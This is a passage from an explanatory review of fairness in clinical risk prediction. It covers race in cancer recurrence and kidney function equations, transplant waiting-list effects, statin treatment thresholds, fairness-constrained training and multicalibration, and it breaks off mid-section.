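Many of these differences are based on only a few patients. The confidence interval for missed recurrences in Black patients ran from 2.1% to 15.5% in the model without race and from 1.8% to 13.4% in the model with it. Khor and colleagues summarised unfairness as the difference between the best and worst groups, which random variation tends to exaggerate. For the separate models, they estimated the gap in missed recurrences at 1.2 percentage points, but the confidence interval of 1.7 to 13.1 does not contain that estimate. The poor calibration slope for Black patients is better supported, since its confidence interval excludes 1.

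Small groups also limit how much a model can learn from race. When Khor and colleagues let race change the effect of every predictor, the calibration slope for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients was 0.58. The group had only about 60 recurrences within three years, too few to estimate so many separate effects reliably.

### From predictions to chemotherapy

Worse predictions matter only if they change what happens to patients. In *Evaluating Long-Term Health Disparity Impacts of Clinical Algorithms*, Khor, Basu and colleagues simulated 30 years of outcomes for 4,839 patients with stage II or III colon cancer. They compared current practice with two versions of a tool that recommends chemotherapy after surgery, one with race as an input and one without. They measured health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year.

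Compared with current practice, the tool with race improved average health by 0.048 QALYs and reduced the racial gap by 0.20. Omitting race hardly changed average health, but 13% fewer Black patients received chemotherapy. Black patients lost 0.07 QALYs on average, and the racial gap widened by 0.13. The gap widened in 94% of the simulations that varied the model's assumptions.

*Incorporating Equity into Healthcare Decision Making Around New Technologies* (Khor, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, describes the method. Khor used an existing survival calculator from the MD Anderson Cancer Center, and patients received chemotherapy if their predicted risk of death within five years exceeded 15%. Khor removed race by setting its coefficient to zero and left the rest of the calculator unchanged. Some institutions do this, but refitting the calculator without race might have done less harm. The result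 also depends on how well chemotherapy works. Khor took its effect from published studies, which suggested that it roughly halves the rate of recurrence or death.

The simulation addresses a weakness of the 2023 study, which identified recurrences from patients' use of health care. Recurrences can go unrecorded in patients who get treatment late or never. Khor reviewed the clinical notes of 342 patients to estimate the delay between actual and recorded recurrence, and added a stage to the simulation for recurrences not yet recorded.

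Poor data can be a reason to distrust a model, but also a reason to include race in it. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares an algorithm that ignores race with one that lets family history of colorectal cancer count differently for Black and White people. Family history can be a less informative predictor for Black patients if their records are poorer. In that case, the adjustment need not assume any biological difference between the groups, because it accounts for differences in how informative the same entry in a medical record is.

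### Estimating kidney function

Glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Researchers can measure it by giving a patient a substance and tracking how fast the kidneys remove it. This is too laborious for routine care, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product whose level in the blood rises as the kidneys fail.

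Earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. The developers of the widely used 2009 equation therefore multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dl, the equation is

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black.

In 2021 the developers refitted it to the same data without race:

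estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 mg/dl, the 2009 equation estimates his kidney function at 21.4 if he is Black and 18.5 if he is not. The 2021 equation gives 19.7 in both cases. In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. Under the 2009 equation, this man could qualify at this creatinine level only if he was not Black.

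The developers tested the equations on 579 Black and 3,471 non-Black participants whose GFR had been measured directly. They also tested equations that use cystatin C, another blood marker of kidney function. The table shows median errors in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface area, and a positive error means the estimate was typically too high.

| Equation | Error, Black | Error, non-Black | Gap | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black / non-Black |
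|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| 2009 creatinine, race term dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 | 86.4% / 89.5% |
| 2021 creatinine, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| Cystatin C, without race | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 84.6% / 88.9% |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C, without race | −0.1 | +2.9 | 3.0 | 90.5% / 90.8% |

Dropping the race term from the kidney function equation left a large error for Black participants and did not change the estimates for other participants. Refitting the equation without race spread the error across both groups, but the gap between their errors remained 7.6. The developers also varied the proportion of Black participants in the data used to fit the equation, from none to all. This changed each group's error but not the gap.

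### Sufficiency for a measured quantity

Because GFR is a quantity, the natural test is whether average measured GFR is the same in both groups at any given estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues applied this test to medical costs. Full sufficiency would also require the estimate to be equally reliable in both groups.

The median errors test sufficiency only indirectly, because they cover each group as a whole instead of comparing patients with the same estimate. If the errors are similar at every level, a refitted estimate of 60 typically corresponds to a measured GFR of about 64 in Black patients and 56 in others, compared with about 56 and 59.5 under the 2009 equation. Removing race therefore moved the equation further from sufficiency. The size of this change near the transplant threshold of 20 is unclear, because only 14 Black participants in the test data had a measured GFR below 30.

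The refitted equation almost eliminated the gap between Black and non-Black participants on another accuracy measure, the share of estimates within 30% of measured GFR. That share had been 4.4 percentage points lower in Black participants. The gap narrowed partly because accuracy fell by three points among non-Black participants.

Critics of removing race have defended the old equation using a criterion closer to separation. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that it led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. Sufficiency and separation conflict less here than in most risk prediction because kidney estimates can be fairly accurate. If an estimate is calibrated in both groups, is linearly related to measured GFR, and explains 85% of its variation within each group, then at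 the same measured GFR the groups' average estimates would differ by only 15% of the difference between the groups' means. The means in the test data were 84 and 75, which gives a difference of about 1.3. Predictions of whether a cancer will return are much less certain, so a calibrated model can leave a far larger gap in error rates.

Whether removing race makes the kidney equation fairer also depends on what doctors want the estimate to predict. Khor and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which removing race reduced the difference in the risk of kidney failure and death between Black and White patients. They regard this as a possible drawback because it could divert attention from a real disparity. But if doctors want to predict kidney failure, a smaller difference in risk between Black and White patients with the same estimate brings the equation closer to sufficiency. Removing race can therefore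 make the estimate a fairer guide to future kidney failure while making it a less fair measure of current kidney function.

### Why the profession accepted the errors

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020 to reconsider the use of race. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, its members spent ten months comparing 26 approaches and heard testimony from patients and clinicians. They considered how accurate each approach was, whether laboratories could adopt it quickly, how it would affect care, and whether it put patients first. The National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021) announced their recommendation to adopt the refitted equation and use cystatin C more often to confirm results.

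Despite its errors, the refitted equation was more accurate than simply dropping the race term, which some hospitals had already done and which caused twice the typical error in Black patients. Every laboratory could apply the refitted equation to the creatinine tests it already ran. Its developers noted that the errors were generally smaller than the 30% margin doctors accept for many decisions. They also argued that sharing the error across everyone may be more equitable than leaving it all with Black patients. *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022), the task force's final report, called for the whole country to adopt the same approach and for investment in better methods that do not need race.

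There was also evidence that the old correction was unreliable outside the populations that produced it. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* compares estimates with and without the race term in Black adults. In one study of 494 people, the 2009 equation overestimated GFR by 13.3 with the term and had no average error without it. Removing the term also raised the share of estimates within 30% of measured GFR from 65% to 78%. But among HIV-negative participants in another study, the equation was 5.1 too high with the term and 8.2 too low without it. A single multiplier for everyone recorded as Black could not be right for all these populations.

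Williams objects that the old equation did not need correcting and that the change harms people who are not Black. Because their estimates of kidney function rose, 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, and others would move to a less severe stage. The developers projected a smaller net change, from 25.2 to 22.0 million non-Black adults with the disease. The number of Black adults with it would rise from 4.6 to 5.2 million. Some of those who lose the diagnosis never needed it, but others could miss early treatment.

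### Diagnoses and drug doses since 2021

The number of diagnoses that change depends on who is tested. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, reclassified one in three of its Black patients after it stopped using race, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*. In a European population study, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that chronic kidney disease became more common among participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin and less common among others. But the old and new equations gave the same diagnosis for about 99% of participants. Hospital patients are often close to a diagnostic threshold, while most people in a general population have kidneys healthy enough to be far from one.

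Lower estimates can also restrict treatment. A 50-year-old Black man whose estimate was 32 under the 2009 equation gets about 29 under the new one. If doctors avoid prescribing a drug to patients with estimates below 30, he can no longer have it, even if his true GFR is above that level. For non-Black patients, the new equation's higher estimates can lead to drugs or doses their kidneys cannot handle.

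Research on drug dosing has mostly identified these dangers without counting the patients harmed. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, explains the new equation and the evidence behind it. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* adds that the studies used to develop the equations typically did not include cancer patients. This gap is serious because kidney function affects the safe dose of some chemotherapy drugs.

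### Transplant waiting lists

The effects on transplants are much better documented. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American waiting list, banned race-based estimates from July 2022. In January 2023 it began requiring transplant centres to find Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and give them credit for the lost waiting time.

Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before and after the ban. The proportion of Black candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. Black patients' share of all kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Their chance of getting a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of listing rose by 3.2 percentage points, to 26.9%.

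These changes cannot all be effects of the new equation. The chance of a transplant within a year rose just as much for Asian candidates, whose results had never been adjusted for race, and by 1.2 points for White candidates. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every group. The period after the ban also overlaps with the waiting-time credits, so Li's comparison cannot separate the effects of the two policies.

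HealthDay (2026) reports on a more direct study of the credits, in which Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant trends among 181,314 candidates before and after the credits began. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates received credits, with a median of 1.7 years each. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. Transplant rates then declined slowly at the same pace in both groups, so the relative gain for Black candidates persisted. The researchers caution in Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* that centres have applied the policy unevenly.

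Many patients who might have benefited received no credit. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, followed 274 Black patients in Chicago whom the network had identified as possibly eligible. Of these, 109 received credit, averaging 2.7 years, while another 104 had no suitable old laboratory results on file. Patients often have blood tests at clinics and emergency departments whose records the transplant centre cannot see, so those with the most fragmented care may be the hardest to compensate.

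The transplant results show that the old equation had practical consequences and that reversing them helped Black candidates, but not that the new equation estimates kidney function more accurately. Any change that lowered Black patients' estimates would have moved some of them up the list.

### The case for each choice

Without race, the same score corresponded to different levels of risk or kidney function in different groups, but the errors had opposite effects on care. The recurrence model made minority patients seem to be at lower risk, so fewer qualified for close monitoring. Black patients seemed sicker under the kidney equation, so they qualified for specialist care and transplants sooner. This difference helps explain why omitting race was criticised in the recurrence model but accepted in the kidney equation, although the statistical failure was of the same kind. Earlier access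 to care is a weak general defence of the kidney equation, however, because a low estimate can also lead doctors to withhold a useful drug.

The case for including race is that patients need accurate predictions. A Black patient with a 15% risk of recurrence does not benefit from a score of 10% just because a White patient with the same readings also scores 10%. Khor and colleagues use race to represent the effects of racism and unequal care that the other data miss, not as a biological cause, and they call this a practical but short-term solution. Khor's dissertation cites similar problems with removing race from other tools. After race was removed from a calculator for urinary tract infections, more Black children faced unnecessary catheterisation, and removing it from a lung cancer tool made doctors less likely to offer Black patients potentially curative surgery.

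The case against using a race term is that it takes an average difference between groups in a particular dataset and applies it to individuals according to a label. The kidney correction was wrong for many Black people outside that dataset and had no clear meaning for patients of mixed race. It also delayed some patients' access to transplants on the basis of that label alone. Someone who accepts all of Khor's findings can still object to a rule that gives two people with identical test results different access to scarce treatment. It may be reasonable to accept small errors shared across groups in order to end that practice, provided they rarely change decisions for the worse.

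Much of the disagreement would disappear if doctors had a better measurement to use in place of race. They largely have one for kidney function. The race-free equation that combines creatinine and cystatin C reduces the gap in typical error between the two groups from 7.6 to 3.0 and puts about 90% of estimates in both groups within 30% of measured GFR. The recurrence model has no substitute yet. Khor and colleagues suggest that adding other illnesses, biomarkers or newer treatments to the model could change their findings, but until researchers identify predictors that account for the difference in recurrence, leaving race out will continue to make predictions less accurate for some patients.

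## Calibrated risks or equal error rates in statin decisions

A risk score that is wrong for one group does the most harm when a guideline ties treatment to a risk threshold. Until 2026, American guidelines classed a ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke between 7.5% and 20% as intermediate and anything above that as high. Doctors used these categories to decide whether to offer a statin and at what strength. Researchers at Stanford used the same thresholds to compare two competing definitions of fairness, one requiring predicted risks to be correct in every group and the other requiring equal error rates across groups.

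### Implied thresholds

If patients in group B who score 7.5% have an actual risk of 10%, a guideline threshold of 7.5% is effectively a threshold of 10% actual risk for them. Researchers call this the group's implied threshold. If every score in the group is too low by the same proportion, a patient with an actual risk of 9% scores 6.75% and is not offered a statin.

A short formula gives the trade-off behind any threshold. Write G for what patients gain from treatment if they would otherwise have the event, and H for the harm of treating patients who would not. For a patient with risk t, the expected gain is t × G and the expected harm is (1 − t) × H. The threshold is the risk at which these are equal, so

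H / G = t / (1 − t).

Rothblum and Yona (2022) point out in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* that a threshold of 5% corresponds to a gain 19 times as large as the harm. The ratio is about 12 at a threshold of 7.5% and 9 at group B's implied threshold of 10%.

Rothblum and Yona also ask what doctors should do when they expect a score to be wrong but do not know in which direction. If the threshold is 5% and a patient scores 4%, treating is often safer, because failing to treat a patient whose score is too low causes a much larger loss than treating one whose score is too high. They derive formulas for how far to lower the threshold for a given expected error. Lowering it for everyone would limit the damage in a group whose calibration nobody has checked, though it would not remove a difference between groups.

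The same arithmetic applied nationally when the guidelines changed calculators. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaced the 2018 guideline, and doctors now use PREVENT instead of the older Pooled Cohort Equations. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) puts PREVENT's estimates about 40% to 50% lower. A patient who used to score 7.5% would now score roughly 4%, so keeping the old threshold would have withheld statins from many people who had qualified. The American Heart Association now recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs at a risk of 5% or more, and considers them reasonable from 3% after a discussion with the patient. Trials also supported a lower threshold, since statins did more good than harm at event rates of 3% or more. The new thresholds are the same for everyone, so the implied thresholds still differ wherever validations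 have found that PREVENT overestimates or underestimates a group's risk.

### Net benefit before and after recalibration

Net benefit applies this trade-off to a whole group. For N patients, let TP be the number of treated patients who would have the event and FP the number of treated patients who would not. Then

NB = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t).

The last factor converts unneeded treatments into the same unit as needed ones. For every 1,000 patients, a net benefit of 0.02 is equivalent to treating 20 who need treatment and none who don't.

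The table shows an invented group of 1,000 patients whose scores are all three quarters of their actual risk.

| Original score | Recalibrated score | Patients | Events without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 400 | 16 |
| 6% | 8% | 300 | 24 |
| 9% | 12% | 200 | 24 |
| 15% | 20% | 100 | 20 |

With a threshold of 7.5%, each unneeded treatment cancels 0.0811 of a needed one. Using the original scores, doctors treat 300 patients, of whom 44 would have an event and 256 would not:

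NB = 0.044 − 0.256 × 0.0811 = 0.0232.

After recalibration they also treat the 300 patients whose score rises from 6% to 8%:

NB = 0.068 − 0.532 × 0.0811 = 0.0249.

The improvement is equivalent to about 1.6 needed treatments per 1,000 patients. It is small because the newly treated patients are just above the threshold. An untreated patient with a 10% risk loses five times as much as one with an 8% risk.

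Error rates change far more than net benefit. Recalibration raises sensitivity from 52% to 81% and the false positive rate from 28% to 58%. Although treatment decisions improve, an auditor might see the gap in error rates between this group and another widen or narrow, depending on the other group's rates.

### Training models for equal error rates

In 2019 Stephen Pfohl and other researchers trained a heart-risk model to have similar error rates across groups. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, measured the drawbacks of such training much more widely. They used records from 198,644 patients at Stanford, 8.1 million in a national insurance database and 26,170 in intensive care in Boston. The outcomes included death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. Comparing groups by race, sex and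 age gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and characteristic.

A model normally learns by minimising its prediction error. The researchers had it minimise

prediction error + λ × difference between groups,

where a larger λ puts more weight on equality. They tried six versions of the penalty, each at ten strengths. Some penalised differences in scores between whole groups, which is a violation of independence. Others compared only patients with the same outcome, as separation requires, or only patients who had the outcome.

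Without a penalty, the Stanford readmission model ranked risk less accurately among Black patients than among Asian patients, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.78, but its average calibration error was below one percentage point in every racial group. Penalising group differences in scores among patients with the same outcome reduced performance within nearly every group and generally worsened calibration. The independence penalty had more varied effects, in one case raising the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Some penalties did not reduce the differences they targeted, and one meant to equalise scores between men and women who were later readmitted widened the gap. The researchers caution that other ways of enforcing equality might do less harm to performance and calibration.

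A lower AUC harms patients only if it changes their care, and none of these predictions was tied to a treatment. Two studies in 2022 used statin guidelines to connect predictions to treatment. Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) describes one of them, led by Agata Foryciarz.

Foryciarz and colleagues used data on 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six long-running heart studies, divided into four groups (Black women, Black men, non-Black women and non-Black men). They compared an ordinary model that included race and sex, the same model recalibrated separately for each group, and a model trained with a penalty for unequal error rates at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds. For each model, they measured how far the implied threshold was from the guideline's. The table gives the implied thresholds for all groups together.

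| Guideline threshold | Ordinary model | Recalibrated by group | Trained for equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |

The penalty brought error rates closer together, and at the 7.5% threshold the standard deviation of the four groups' false positive rates fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. But doctors who followed the guideline with this model would have considered statins for people whose actual risk was only 4.2%, and would not have classed anyone as high-risk until their actual risk was about 44% (confidence interval 33% to 53%). The AUC barely changed, falling from 0.827 to 0.822.

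Recalibration by group was clearly better at 7.5%, where it brought the implied threshold closer to the guideline's in every group. It also increased the differences in false negative rates, as expected when risks differ between groups. It did less well at 20%. The implied threshold for Black men moved from about 17% to 27%, and implied thresholds varied between groups about as much as in the model trained for equal error rates. The ordinary model's implied thresholds were the most consistent of the three at 20%. Only about 2,560 people were available to recalibrate four groups, and few of them were at high risk.

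In the other 2022 study, *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues measured net benefit directly, using insurance claims from patients aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. They assumed that a statin lowers everyone's ten-year risk by 27.5%. Treating 1,000 people with a 7.5% risk would then prevent about 21 events, so a 7.5% threshold implies that treating them does as much harm as 21 events.

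The researchers compared ordinary training on all patients with training a separate model for each group, penalising differences in performance between groups, and maximising performance in whichever group had the worst results. They made these comparisons by race, ethnicity and sex, and for patients with diabetes, kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis.

No alternative consistently gave more net benefit than ordinary training. A few gave slightly more in some groups, but only because their predicted risks were better calibrated near the threshold. The researchers then adjusted the threshold for each group to the score at which actual risk was 7.5% or 20%. In the hypothetical group above, where scores are three quarters of actual risk, the 7.5% threshold would become a score of about 5.6%. After this adjustment, no alternative improved on ordinary training for any group.

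They also tested penalties for unequal error rates. A weak penalty slightly improved calibration and reduced net benefit little or not at all. Strong penalties pushed everyone's predicted risk towards the average and clearly reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Most of that loss came from miscalibration, not from poorer ranking, so adjusting the thresholds recovered much of it. But the adjustment also undid the penalty's effect, leaving error rates at least as unequal as under ordinary training.

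### What the result assumes

The result holds only if outcomes are recorded equally well in every group. Suppose hospitals record all of the heart attacks in group A but only three quarters of those in group B. A score calibrated to these records will assign a risk of 7.5% to patients in group B whose actual risk is 10%. Their implied threshold is then 10%. Validation against the same records will not detect this error, and recalibration will not correct it because it uses the same incomplete outcomes. Pfohl and colleagues cite the care-management score, which looked fair only when judged by cost, as a serious example of this problem. They recommend finding out how the error arises and checking the score against a better measure of the outcome.

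The 2022 analysis also assumes that treatment is worth the same to patients with equal risk. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, show what can go wrong when this assumption fails. In their example, two groups of equal size have the same base rate and the same best threshold, 6.25%. Treating a sick patient adds 60 points of quality of life in one group and 45 in the other, and the harm of unneeded treatment differs in the same proportion. A diagnostic model finds 90% of cases in the first group and 98% in the second.

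Compared with treating everyone, using the model lowers net benefit by 0.017 in the first group and raises it by 0.023 in the second, so average net benefit is higher with the model. But in quality of life, the first group loses 1.04 points per person and the second gains 1.02, so treating everyone is slightly better overall. The two measures disagree because net benefit counts needed treatments, and here a needed treatment is worth more in the first group. Wang and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit separately in each group as a warning check. In this example, the check would point to using the model in the second group and treating everyone in the first, which is better than applying either policy to both groups.

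### Tests since 2025

Newer work supports the case for calibration, although none of it repeats the statin experiments. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out which fairness criteria the best possible model would meet under six patterns of difference between groups. If the model uses group membership, it satisfies sufficiency under all six. Equal error rates are guaranteed under only one pattern, in which a disease is more common in one group but presents identically in both, and only if the model does not use group membership.

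Their simulation results were consistent with this argument. Adding group membership generally raised net benefit when it carried extra information about risk, while sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions. A fall in one group's sensitivity therefore does not necessarily mean worse decisions for its patients. The argument has limits when the data do not represent the patients for whom doctors will use the model. If both outcome and group affect who enters a dataset, even the best model for that dataset may not be sufficient in the wider population. The real data in the study also came from a census survey on income and health insurance, not from patients.

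In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, published in *Epidemiology* in December 2025, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) used data on 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They imagined doctors offering a lifestyle programme to anyone with at least a 15% risk of developing type 2 diabetes within five years.

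They argue that ordinary net benefit is a poor way to compare groups. If nobody gets the programme, net benefit is zero in every group, although many more people develop diabetes in some groups than in others. Their alternative, subgroup net benefit, is

sNB = 1 − base rate + λ × NB,

where λ now stands for the proportion of cases that treatment prevents, 0.58 for this programme. A score of 1 means that the group is free of the disease's burden.

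With no programme, subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people was 9,801 for White participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that included ethnicity raised these figures to 9,808 and 9,435, reducing the gap by 48. Omitting ethnicity from the model led it to underestimate risk in Asian participants and lowered their net benefit by 32 per 10,000. Offering the programme to a random 5% of people narrowed the gap by 25 but left both groups worse off than offering it to nobody, an outcome that critics of equality constraints call levelling down.

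Two other studies show why the method of recalibration matters. In *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk*, a model predicting low blood sodium in older people had no net benefit at any threshold before recalibration. Afterward, it gained about two needed detections per 10,000 people at a threshold of 0.2%. But *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* reports that a single adjustment for all patients improved overall calibration while widening the differences between groups.

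### Who bears the missed cases

Researchers who want equal error rates object that a calibrated score can leave one group with most of the missed cases. The table shows two invented groups of 1,000 people whose predicted risks are correct. Doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 7.5%, which here means everyone with a risk of 12%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 4% risk | 800 | 200 |
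| People with a 12% risk | 200 | 800 |
| Future events without treatment | 56 | 104 |
| Events among untreated people | 32 (57%) | 8 (8%) |
| False positive rate | 19% | 79% |

The doctors miss more than half of group A's future cases and very few of group B's. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* treats such a difference as a fairness concern because one group's true outcomes go undetected more often. The ordinary statin model in the 2022 study by Pfohl and colleagues also missed cases unevenly. Its sensitivity and false positive rate were both highest in Black patients and lowest in Asian patients, so Asian patients had the largest share of missed cases and Black patients had the highest rate of unneeded treatment.

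Equalising sensitivity in the invented groups would give a worse decision to everyone whose treatment changed. To miss as small a share of cases in group A as in group B, doctors would have to treat about 690 of the 800 people with a 4% risk. Group A's net benefit would then fall from 0.010 to −0.016, which is worse than treating nobody. Or they could miss more cases in group B by withholding statins from about 430 people with a 12% risk.

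The objection is much stronger when cases go undetected because the model has less information about one group. Suppose group A's medical records contain so little information that the model assigns everyone in the group its average risk, 5.6%. The score is still calibrated, but doctors treat nobody and miss all 56 cases, including 24 among people whose actual risk is 12%. A comparison of missed cases would detect this problem, but a calibration check would not, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* therefore recommends pairing calibration plots for each group with measures of discrimination.

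Group A needs better records or more tests. Equalising error rates is not necessarily the right remedy, because it could mean treating fewer people in group B, which would not help group A. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* still favours training constraints that reduce differences in missed cases, but it accepts that these can lower overall accuracy or help minority groups unevenly, and it asks developers to justify the trade-off on clinical grounds.

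The statin argument is also weaker where no agreed threshold links a score to a treatment. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) examines models that predict which patients will leave opioid addiction treatment early. It compares false positive rates to check whether a model wrongly flags patients in some groups more often than in others. If being flagged brings suspicion instead of help, patients have reason to care about their group's false positive rate even when the predicted risks are correct.

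### Scarce places and fixed thresholds

When places are scarce, equalizing error rates can sacrifice much less total benefit. Suppose a clinic has room for only 400 of the 1,000 people with a 12% risk in the table. Because they all have the same risk, the total benefit doesn't depend on who gets the places. A lottery would give about 80 places to group A and 320 to group B, reaching 17% of future cases in A and 37% in B. Giving 140 places to A and 260 to B would reach 30% in both groups without reducing the total benefit. But a person with a 12% risk would then have a 70% chance of a place in group A and only about a 33% chance in group B.

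In practice, few people have exactly the same risk, so favouring one group usually involves a trade-off. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimated this trade-off for lung cancer screening in 480,488 people. They aimed to help the worst-off group, not to equalise error rates. The best threshold was a risk of 1.5%, which selected nearly 5% of people, but they assumed that only 3% or 1% could be scanned. They then tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth of people and for everyone else.

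With a 3% cap, switching from the policy with the greatest total benefit to the one that most helped the most deprived fifth gave that fifth an extra 4.2 units of benefit per 10,000 people. One unit is worth as much as preventing one case of the disease. The switch reduced the benefit across the whole population by 0.8 units per 10,000. With a 1% cap, the gain was 2.8 and the loss was 0.7. The researchers describe the overall losses as very small, but the benefit of screening was also small. Even without a cap, it averaged at most about 2.7 units per 10,000, assuming the fifths were equal in size, and a loss of 0.8 is nearly a third of that.

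If policy requires a hospital to treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 5%, the hospital cannot make up for a miscalibrated score by choosing another threshold for one group, so it has to correct the score itself. Training the score for equal error rates instead may leave the groups with different implied thresholds. If treatment works unusually well in one group, the threshold will be too high for that group, and even a calibrated score will leave some people untreated who would benefit.

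Policymakers can reduce missed cases by changing who qualifies for statins, without altering anyone's ten-year risk estimate. Younger adults have few heart attacks within ten years, so a ten-year threshold misses most of their future cases. Under the 2026 guideline, statins are therefore also reasonable for selected adults aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% but whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that nearly 25 million more American adults are eligible for statins than under the previous guideline. The largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk and a raised 30-year risk. Many of them will take a statin for decades even though they would never have had a heart attack without it.

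## Emergency admission models, small groups and outcomes that clinicians decide

When an emergency department runs short of hospital beds, patients who need one can wait for hours. A model that predicts admission soon after patients arrive lets staff start looking for a bed before the doctor formally decides to admit them. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, examined both sufficiency and separation in such models. If scores are too low for one group, staff may start looking for beds later for its patients than for others who are just as likely to need one. If the model misses a larger share of one group's admissions, more of its patients have to wait for the doctor's decision before staff start looking.

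The adult data cover 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2011 to 2019, of which 29.5% ended in admission. The children's data cover 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital in the summer of 2019, of which 16.3% ended in admission. At the adult hospital, 39% of visits by White patients ended in admission, compared with 35% of visits by Asian patients and 14% of visits by Black or Hispanic patients. The rate was 35% for men and 26% for women.

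With base rates this far apart, no realistic model can satisfy both criteria, so Lett and colleagues used a separate method for each. The first corrects calibration within groups after training. The second trains the model to be accurate overall while lowering the highest miss rate in any group. Because it does not require equal miss rates, it does not reward making predictions worse for groups whose miss rates are already low. They compared uncorrected models, models corrected for race and gender separately, and models corrected for every combination of the two. They repeated each comparison 100 times, training on a random half of the data and testing on the other half.

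### Errors that single-attribute checks miss

A score can be calibrated by race and by sex and still be badly wrong for one combination of the two. Suppose a hospital whose patients are mostly White men gives 10,000 people a score of 20%.

| Group | Patients | Outcomes predicted | Actual outcomes | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40% |
| Black men | 900 | 180 | 160 | 17.8% |
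| White women | 900 | 180 | 160 | 17.8% |
| White men | 8,100 | 1,620 | 1,640 | 20.2% |

The outcome occurs in 200 of the 1,000 Black patients, 1,800 of the 9,000 White patients, 200 of the 1,000 women and 1,800 of the 9,000 men, which is 20% of each group. An auditor who checked race and sex separately would therefore find nothing wrong, even though Black women have twice their predicted risk.

If the totals by race and by sex are correct, 20 extra outcomes among Black women must be balanced by 20 fewer among Black men, 20 fewer among White women and 20 more among White men. Those 20 outcomes are 20% of the smallest group but only 0.2% of the largest. Checking one attribute at a time therefore protects the smallest subgroups least. Computer scientists call this problem fairness gerrymandering, although it can arise unintentionally.

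Measures that weight errors by group size can hide the same problem. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns that a small group may add little to such a measure even when the predictions for that group are far off. Black women are 1% of the patients in the example, so the 20-point error in predictions for them would count as only 0.2 percentage points.

### Multicalibration step by step

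Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. It starts from a list of groups, which may overlap, such as women, Black women and people over 75 with diabetes. For every listed group S and every score r, it requires

|P(Y = 1 | R = r, S) − r| ≤ α,

where α is the largest error the developers will tolerate. The algorithm works by repeated correction.

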